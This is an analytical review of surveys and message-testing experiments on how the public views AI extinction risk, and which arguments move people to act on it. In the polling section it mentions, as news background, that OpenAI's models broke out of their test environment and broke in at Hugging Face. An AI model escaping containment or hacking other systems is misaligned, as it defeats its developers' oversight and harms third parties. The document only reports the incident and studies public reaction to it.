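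The promise of a very good future had the largest effect, but few people expect one. The Americans in the first survey thought the future would be only slightly better than the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they judged extinction (a correlation of 0.51). People who expect the next thousand years to resemble the last may not think that losing those years is much worse than the deaths extinction would cause. People may also set a high standard for a future worth having. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people would, on average, create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. The Center campaigns on this subject, so it has a reason to stress that result.

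Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing it. But the 71 people in their committed group came from an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, so they had probably met the argument for this view many times. They may have adopted it after joining these communities, like the women activists whose beliefs changed once they knew people in a movement.

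Many people still care about human extinction. In the first survey, 78% called it bad, and the average answer on whether it needs to be prevented was 6 out of 7.

### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. They asked about extinction from any cause. Between 66% and 70% of participants said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

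The median estimate of the probability of human extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants, although the difference could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues compare these estimates with a survey of 80 specialists, whose median was 6%. So a belief that extinction is practically impossible does not explain why people ignore it.

People do set a high bar for putting extinction prevention first. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

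Some of these answers contradict each other. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But when asked how probable extinction would have to be to justify that priority, 71% of the same people gave a figure above their own estimate of the risk. The two shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of participants must have given both answers. Many had probably never considered the question and were making up their minds as they answered.

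Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a city of a million people, which lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Everyone then weighed extinction against five current issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

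The other experiment taught people expected value reasoning for 10 to 15 minutes. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Of those who took the training, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. Their threshold barely changed, and their average priority score was −0.69, compared with −0.68 for people without the training. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%, so more of them than before thought it too unlikely to be the top priority.

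The researchers conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own control groups give some reason to doubt this. People who had received no intervention leaned towards prioritising extinction in the first experiment (0.54) and current issues in the second (−0.68), on the same scale and only two months apart. That gap of 1.2 points is far larger than any change the researchers produced through reasoning. Question order may explain it, since only the second group had estimated the chance of extinction before setting priorities. Priorities may therefore depend on what people are asked first, even if they resist argument.

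A high threshold isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Expected value depends on how far a given effort would lower the risk, but the researchers asked people how high the risk was. Someone may rank healthcare first because governments know how to build hospitals. Most participants thought society could do something about extinction. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the power to reduce the risk at 5.8 for governments, 4.9 for companies, 4.0 for social movements and 3.0 for typical citizens. These ratings may matter more for recruitment than the 30% threshold, because van Zomeren and colleagues found that people who believe in their group's power are more likely to act.

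### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer a different explanation for the weak response to warnings of extinction. They propose three psychological barriers: people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these barriers applies to AI. Existential risk came last of six themes in their message test, but that result can't show which barrier, if any, was responsible.

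The first barrier comes from terror management theory, which holds that awareness of our own death would terrify us without defences against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* describes two kinds of defence. While people are conscious of a thought of death, they push it away, for example by switching off the news or telling themselves that they aren't at risk. Once they are no longer conscious of it, they cling more tightly to their culture's values and their own sense of worth.

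Most of the experiments concern the second kind. Typically, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. After a few minutes' distraction, they all judge an essay that praises or attacks their country. Those who wrote about death are expected to defend the country more strongly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites an earlier review of 277 such experiments that found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

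More careful studies have mostly failed to find the effect. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated a well-known version of the experiment with more than 2,200 people. Some laboratories followed detailed advice from the original researchers and others worked without it, but neither group found the effect. Data collection ran through the months around Donald Trump's first election, which may have affected the results, and at least one of the original researchers had objected to the timing.

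Treger and colleagues also had five failures. In one, 47 people wrote about the sudden end of all human life, which is much closer to a warning about superintelligence. Their later judgements did not differ detectably from those of 41 people who wrote about dental pain, though a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The effect shrank once they adjusted for journals' preference for positive findings, and in several analyses it disappeared.

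One part of the theory has held up. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025, *Registered Replication Report*) found, across 22 laboratories in 11 countries, that writing about death brings death-related words to mind, for instance by leading people to complete "COFF _ _" as "coffin". But there is little good evidence that these reminders then make people defensive about their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on that effect when they argue that people will dismiss a message as stark as "everyone dies".

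The failed experiments did not test the simpler defence of looking away. A person may well scroll past a video about extinction because it is unpleasant. That seems the more plausible worry for campaigners, but the size of the Dutch peace marches showed that not everyone looks away.

### Misjudging exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling at regular intervals. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The 64th square alone would need more than nine quintillion grains. People tend to expect growth much closer to a straight line. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error matters because AI systems that help build better AI systems could make progress accelerate, and people who expect steady progress will see no need to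 hurry.

This barrier has the best evidence of the three. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. When the researchers helped other participants work through the increase step by step, those participants made more accurate estimates and became more supportive of social distancing.

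People who know about the bias still tend to underestimate exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which more than 80% of participants who had to estimate case numbers believed that other people would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. They did better when they saw doubling times instead of growth rates. For example, "doubles every three days" is easier to grasp than "grows by 26% a day", though both describe the same epidemic. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found that estimates were also much more accurate when people saw a graph with a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

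It is less certain that the bias explains public inaction on AI. The ability of AI systems has no single agreed measure like an epidemic's case count, and a person who understands compound growth may still doubt that the trend will continue. The bias should also make people underestimate the danger, yet Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction is almost the same as the specialists'. Americans may still be wrong about how soon it could happen. If so, this error should be fairly easy to correct, since a doubling time takes one sentence to state.

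### No personal point of reference

The third barrier is the self-reference effect, originally the finding that people remember information better if they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend it from memory to motivation, arguing that few people engage with warnings about an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. That is a large step, since people remember plenty of things about themselves that they never act on.

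The researchers cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when news broke about a Californian teenager who had died after long conversations with a chatbot, while searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low. The researchers concede that search figures are volatile and follow the news. The jump could simply reflect heavy coverage of the teenager's death.

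They also discuss an awkward case for their theory, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion even though no viewer had lived through such a war. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Viewers of *The Terminator* have also seen pictures of an AI takeover, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that those pictures make the danger seem like fiction. If familiar images can make a danger seem either more or less real, the theory does not predict much.

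Even a strong personal connection may not be enough, as the inaction of most sympathisers near Three Mile Island showed.

### Large numbers and distant people

Two other explanations have some support. One is scope insensitivity, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Coleman and colleagues adapted their question about the city from a method for reducing scope insensitivity in charitable giving. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as that city, and participants lowered their threshold for extinction after making the comparison, so they had perhaps not fully grasped its scale before. But they may also have been trying to be consistent, since a higher figure for the whole world than for a city would look foolish.

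The effect of psychological distance is better established, at least for distance in time. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) report that people feel more concern for those alive now than for future people, and less still for more distant generations. They also report that roughly 25% of the US population feels strong concern for near and distant generations alike. According to Syropoulos (2025), three online studies with more than 8,700 people found that brief prompts to consider long-term consequences can extend moral concern to future generations.

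The quarter of American adults whose values fit the longtermist argument number more than 60 million. Given the size of the campaigns, only a minute fraction of them can be doing anything about existential risk. Distance in time is also a poor explanation for inaction on superintelligence, because companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade and anyone who believes the warnings is worried about their own children.

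### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

People who reject the argument from existential risk may not have understood it, or may weigh it differently. The table of responses to Parfit's question allows a rough division. In the British groups, 23% found extinction uniquely bad without any help. The reminder raised this to 50%, so perhaps 27% had not thought about the long term. The very good future raised it to 77%, so about another 27% seem to accept that losing a good future would matter but doubt that ours will be good enough. The remaining 23% did not find extinction uniquely bad even given a very good future. The American figures, in the same order, are 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%.

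This estimate treats the randomly assigned groups as interchangeable and takes every answer at face value, so the exact shares mean little. Still, it suggests that failing to consider the future explains the responses of only about a quarter of people. At least as many doubt a premise about what the future will be like, and a similar number appear to have different values. The training in expected value supports the same conclusion, because most participants learned the method but kept their priorities. However, Coleman and colleagues note that some may not have known how to apply the method to extinction.

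Some people understand the argument and still have doubts. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that longtermism is unlikely to take lasting hold while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. A parent who puts a child's school ahead of people in the year 10,000 is acting on this partiality, not miscalculating.

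But such a parent may still care whether humanity continues. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, people preferred a small humanity that lasts for hundreds of thousands of years to a larger one that ends sooner. Participants in the 2026 studies also named the loss of all human progress among the strongest reasons extinction would be bad. An appeal to what earlier generations built might reach people who feel nothing for 10¹⁶ hypothetical descendants, though nobody seems to have compared it in a campaign with an appeal about those descendants.

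Explanation appears to change people's minds about how dangerous AI is, which is a separate question from how much they value the far future. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unhindered. Their average estimate was 51% before the talk and 57% after it. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

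These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the speaker co-wrote the study. They were also unusually inclined to agree, since 93% already thought before the talk that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey included no question about whether they planned to do anything about the risk.

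## What surveys show: wide concern, low priority, and reasons for doubt

Pollsters reach people who, unlike the audience at Soares's Harvard talk, have not chosen to hear about extinction. In autumn 2026 those people had plenty of news to react to: OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment in July, Hubinger had published the 10% estimate in September, and major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of the companies' call, so most have at least heard that there is something to worry about.

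### The autumn 2026 polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% had little or no concern. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September.

The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern. Someone can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about extinction whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two. The 38% who chose the strongest answer are probably a better guide to how many people are seriously troubled by the prospect.

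The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, instead asked 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September about the speed of AI development in the United States. They found that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought it was right, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

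People can give that answer for many reasons. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes interviews with Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear is losing work to self-driving trucks, and Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who is deeply concerned about what AI does to children. Neither has to believe in superintelligence to want AI development to slow down. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

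In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62% worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A larger share, 84%, thought AI threatened American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large companies and 60% for illegal immigration.

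In a poll on 18–21 September, The Economist and the pollster YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, without naming any. Among Democrats, 53% answered "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in the same week that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

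These polls differ in wording and sample, but in all of them a majority of Americans say they are uneasy about AI, even when the question mentions the end of humanity.

It is less clear that the summer's events caused much of this unease. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll of 9–11 May. AP-NORC's September figure, which came after the Hugging Face break-in and Hubinger's warning, was 64%, almost the same as Pew's. Pollsters offer different answer options (16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure), so these comparisons could hide a small change, but probably not a large one.

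Reuters and Ipsos have polled people about AI's effect on society since March. In September, 39% said the effect was negative, up from 36% a month earlier and the highest share so far. A rise that small could be due to chance. These figures give little encouragement to campaigners who expect a frightening incident to transform public opinion. Opinion may have changed so little because most people were already worried.

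### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

Salience requires a different kind of question. On 8–12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives these results:

| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
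| The cost of living | 84% |
| Healthcare | 69% |
| The war with Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Many adults who are concerned about AI do not count it among their top voting issues. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 35% counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote. Even if all of that 35% shared the concern about human survival, another 38% of adults had that concern but did not count AI among their most important issues.

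Respondents could also name several issues. The shares add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of these five. Someone could name AI and still care far more about the price of groceries.

On election day, the Associated Press asked voters for the single most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues, including AI, made up the remaining three in ten. PBS News reported the same night that the survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error can't account for the result.

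Other pollsters found much the same order. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy came first for supporters of both parties. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list in October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and 50% said the same of healthcare.

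Gallup also asked about a nearer harm, the construction of data centres. According to EconoTimes, 30% of registered voters said it was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Some of them presumably want more data centres, but Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed having one in their own community and only 21% were in favour. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". None of these polls put data centres and the danger of extinction on the same list, so they don't show whether voters give extinction as much weight.

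Politicians are more likely to think they can ignore an issue when voters give it low priority. In spring 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. A representative whose staff hold this view can know that most constituents worry about AI and still see no political risk in doing nothing about it.

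Voters who do put AI first still lack a clear party to vote for. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Either party could still claim the issue, and Humans in Control is counting on that for 2028. Until one does, even voters who feel strongly about AI have little reason to change their vote.

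There is less evidence from outside the United States, but AI seems to rank higher among people's concerns when they are asked about the longer term. The British research company Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers (GZERO Media, 2026). Many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, alongside lost jobs and misuse.

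Part of the difference must come from the question. People choosing a member of Congress think about this year's bills, while people thinking about the next five years can also consider things that haven't happened yet. The total also combines countries with very different views. People in the United States and Canada had the bleakest view of what AI would do to society, followed by those in France, the UK and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. A campaign that starts from fear would probably have a much harder time in Nigeria than in the UK.

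People who worry about advanced AI but don't make it a priority aren't necessarily mistaken. According to 商傳媒, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about advanced AI, said in October that it was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' studies also set a high threshold for treating extinction as the top priority.

### Did fear of losing control collapse?

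Accounts conflict on how public concern about losing control of AI has changed. In one, the share of people concerned fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while in another it stayed near 60% throughout. If the first is right, campaigners are losing public agreement. If the second is right, they persuaded most people some time ago but have achieved little as a result.

A fall from 67% to 36% is real only if a pollster put the same question to similar people twice and counted the same answers as concern. How much this matters is easy to see from autumn 2026, when several measures of roughly the same fear were available at once. The 62% below comes from the October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, and the other three figures come from a single Quinnipiac poll:

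| What people said | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
| Very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% |
| More concerned about AI agents acting on their own than about people using AI to do harm | 33% |

Someone who compared the first row with the third, or the second with the fourth, could conclude that fear had roughly halved even though nobody had changed their mind. Counting only the strongest answer excludes about half of the people who are concerned, and making people choose between two dangers excludes most of those who fear the other danger more.

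The 2026 polls better fit the account in which concern held steady. The Reuters/Ipsos question was about loss of control, and its 62% is close to the 60% in that account. The polls can't rule out a real dip followed by a recovery after the July break-in. But opinion about the pace of AI barely differed between February and September, and it would be odd for fear of losing control to have nearly doubled over the same period. The safest reading is that around six in ten Americans say they worry about losing control of AI when asked directly, and that a figure near 36% would more likely be due to a stricter question than to lower concern.

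### Why some people reject the warning

The best direct evidence on people's objections is three years old. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, asked those who disagreed to explain why in their own words, and sorted the explanations into themes. The most common theme was that other problems deserved priority, and the second most common was that AI would not cause extinction.

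These two objections have little in common. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent may still accept everything the Center says about AI. This reply was unsurprising, because the statement was about priorities. Counting everyone who disagreed with the statement would group these people with those who found the whole idea absurd.

The second objection has probably weakened more than the first. Sceptics who trust companies to keep their systems contained must now account for the break-in at Hugging Face, although hacking another company is a long way from killing everyone. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since 2023, so it is hard to say how many have changed their minds. The first objection is as strong as it was then, as the October ranking of issues showed.

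Recent polls add another reason for doubt, which is that many people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said AI agents doing so on their own. A voter who fears fraudsters or foreign armies may want tough rules on who can use AI but see no point in banning superintelligence.

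Others expect to benefit from AI. In the same poll, 34% thought it would do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 53% expected more harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but fear for jobs. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI was wonderful for some uses but could make people lazy. Opp expected it to keep progressing and said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

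Some people accept that advanced AI is dangerous but don't want to stop developing it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

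The gap between 65% and 30% is only a rough guide, because the institute campaigns for a halt and the two questions differ in more than their number of options. Still, many people who support a pause when it is the only proposal offered would probably choose something milder if they could, so PauseAI should not count all of them as supporters. But the people who want to stop or slow down together make up 77% of the public, a large audience for measures short of a ban.

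The institute's survey also found that most people expected superhuman AI to arrive whatever anyone did. Doubt that it can be stopped may hurt recruitment more than doubt about the danger does. Evidence might change the minds of people who reject the danger, but those who accept it and think it inevitable have no reason to sign a petition, and more evidence could simply make them gloomier.

### What 3% of AI researchers can tell us

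If the public is worried and AI researchers aren't, the public may be wrong. When University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk.

An open question has an advantage over Quinnipiac's because it doesn't suggest the answer. The researchers came up with their own answers rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement about human survival. The 3% who named existential risk already had it in mind and ranked it above everything else they could think of. So the survey is good evidence that existential risk is not uppermost in most AI researchers' minds, and campaigners exaggerate when they imply that the whole field is preoccupied with it.

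Because each researcher could give only one main worry, the result is poor evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Few drivers would say that dying in a crash is what bothers them most about their journey to work, but nearly all of them wear a seat belt. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and regards a flood of misinformation as certain could sensibly name misinformation. To learn how many researchers think the risk is serious, a survey would have to ask each of them for a probability or to rate several dangers separately.

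The result also depends on how the survey team categorized the answers. A researcher who wrote "loss of control" or "autonomous weapons" might have meant extinction or something much less severe, and a coder had to choose one category. Counting such answers as extinction could raise the 3% figure, though reaching a majority would require a very loose reading of the answers.

The 3% are researchers who raised extinction themselves and put it first, while the 73% are members of the public who expressed at least mild concern when a pollster raised it, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Far fewer than 73% of the public would surely name extinction if pollsters asked them the open question, and more than 3% of researchers would express concern if asked Quinnipiac's question.

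### Which parts of the public to approach

A national average can hide a group that is ready to act. Seismic, a foundation that works on public awareness of AI, looked for such groups by dividing the public in five countries into segments with similar attitudes and comparing the segments' stated willingness to act. This is more useful to a small organisation like PauseAI than a national percentage, because PauseAI cannot talk to 73% of Americans but could find the tenth of them who are most likely to come to a meeting.

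The American polls divide the public more crudely, and the clearest split is by party. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the Economist/YouGov poll of the same month, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious. The parties had looked closer in a YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly.

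The two figures on speed come from different pollsters, so the widening gap may not be real. If it is, one possible cause is that President Trump has spoken against slowing down, and supporters often follow their leaders on issues they haven't thought much about. A campaign that recruits mainly among Democrats because they are easier to recruit could widen the gap faster. It would gain members but risk losing the Republican half of its majority, including the 61% of Republican voters who told Reuters and Ipsos in October that they wanted stricter regulation of AI.

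Age is a less clear guide. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while in YouGov's poll adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right (28% against 18%). The pollsters used different age groups, but a campaign could cite the first poll to justify targeting younger people or the second to justify targeting older people.

Selecting a segment of the public by its survey answers means relying on what people say they are willing to do. Their attitudes don't show whether they have the free time and friends that mattered in Freedom Summer. Exhausted parents, for example, could be the most worried segment in the country but have the least time to take part.

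### What a poll leaves out

Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But the people answering would not directly bear the burden of slower development. None of these polls included a question about what people would give up themselves, such as money in taxes, access to cheaper services or an evening a week.

Most of the questions are also about what somebody else should do. Reuters and Ipsos asked voters whether the Trump administration took the risks of AI seriously enough, and 57% said it did not, while 54% said the same of Congress. Most voters also wanted new regulations (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). These answers may help a lobbyist in a meeting with a senator. They reveal little about recruitment, because someone who thinks safety is the government's job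 can be very worried and still see no role for themselves.

Polls also can't show how the same people would respond to a different message from a campaigner. Measuring that requires experiments that assign messages at random.

The most serious omission is efficacy. The polls measured in detail how dangerous Americans think AI is, how fast they think it is moving and whom they distrust, but not whether they think they can do anything about it, alone or with others. Nobody knows, then, how many of the 73% would agree with Theusch, the truck driver, who raised the point without being asked. After mentioning *The Terminator* and the trucks that might one day drive themselves, he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

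## Which messages make people say they would act: controlled message tests

Researchers can compare messages fairly by randomly assigning people to read different ones. If people who read about lost jobs are then more willing to sign a petition than people who read about extinction, the message is the likely cause, because the two groups were alike to begin with. Several organisations have tested messages about AI, though not all assigned people at random. Most measured whether people said they would act, or weaker evidence, such as which message people found most compelling.

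### Picking the best and worst of four

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each participant answered 15 questions in a best-worst choice format, which pollsters call MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling.

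Suppose a participant sees four messages, one each on jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, because jobs ranks above the other three and both children and weapons rank above extinction. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown, and other answers can supply it.

Now suppose ten people see the same four messages. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. With invented figures:

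| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the real test each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly reliable ranking. Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Weapons did moderately well. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographics, but adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

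Other themes appealed to particular groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Messages about inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The scores in the invented table add up to zero, as they would for any four messages. The table would look the same whether all ten people were ready to march after reading any one of the messages or none of them would do anything. So the existential risk message's last place means only that Americans found it less compelling than the other five. The test had no comparison group that read no message, so the result doesn't show that this message puts people off or has no effect.

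A theme's score also depends on which messages represent it. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and better ones might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

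People may find a message compelling and still not act on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme won the message test, but the test couldn't detect this weakness.

### A British trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab tested arguments about a wider range of harms on 3,467 British adults, in a trial it released in March 2026. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. The 11 arguments covered harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, according to the lab's account in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026).

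On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab presumably set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to match. The scores can't be percentages of people, because that would mean everyone who read about the environment was ready to act.

If so, the index shows the order of the arguments and the relative gaps between them, but not how willing anyone was. Suppose zero stands for people who read nothing about AI, whose willingness averages 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. If reading about the environment raises the average to 3.5, an index score of 14 for extinction means that reading about extinction raises it to 3.07. The environmental argument would then have about seven times the effect, but the two groups' averages would differ by less than half a point.

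The lab's later work suggests small differences are likely. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 UK adults. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms, which they say is typical of message testing.

By the end of the AI trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is stronger evidence that people will act than stated willingness, but the figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which arguments led people to sign or how many would have signed without reading any.

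The British and American results seem to disagree about jobs, which won one test and came well behind the environment in the other. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no environmental messages, so the environment could not have won. On the themes that both tests covered, the order was the same: jobs, then children or relationships, then extinction. (The match between "children" and "relationships" is loose. A message about chatbots and teenagers might do much better in Britain than one about relationships in general.)

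The messages that frighten people may differ from those that get them to act. Transformer reported that the same lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Job losses, which the lab says are the harm people mention most without prompting, also came well behind the environment. On this evidence, a campaign that led with whatever worries people most in polls would have picked the wrong argument.

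The environmental result suits one of Social Change Lab's funders. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a donor, and more than a third of that fund's 2026 grants have gone to groups organising around data centres and AI. This is a good reason to want another group to repeat the trial, though not to dismiss it, since it was pre-registered.

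### Anger and the belief that protest works

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, which also measured fear and anxiety. This fits what van Zomeren and colleagues found about anger in earlier protests. The lab also expected this result, having written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger was the most obvious ingredient of a movement.

The lab could randomly assign the arguments people read but not the emotions they felt. Someone who already resents technology companies may get angrier than other readers and also be more willing to sign a petition, whatever the text says. So the result is weaker evidence for making people angry than for talking about the environment.

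The protest-rights trial points to a different factor, anger. Each participant read a short text that used one of five framings, or an unrelated text for comparison. Ostarek and colleagues wrote more than 30 texts for each framing so that one badly chosen sentence could not spoil a framing's result, as the line about the therapist did for the mental health framing. All five framings made people more favourable to protest rights. The framing about companies using the courts against protesters changed attitudes to the current restrictions most, mainly by making people angry.

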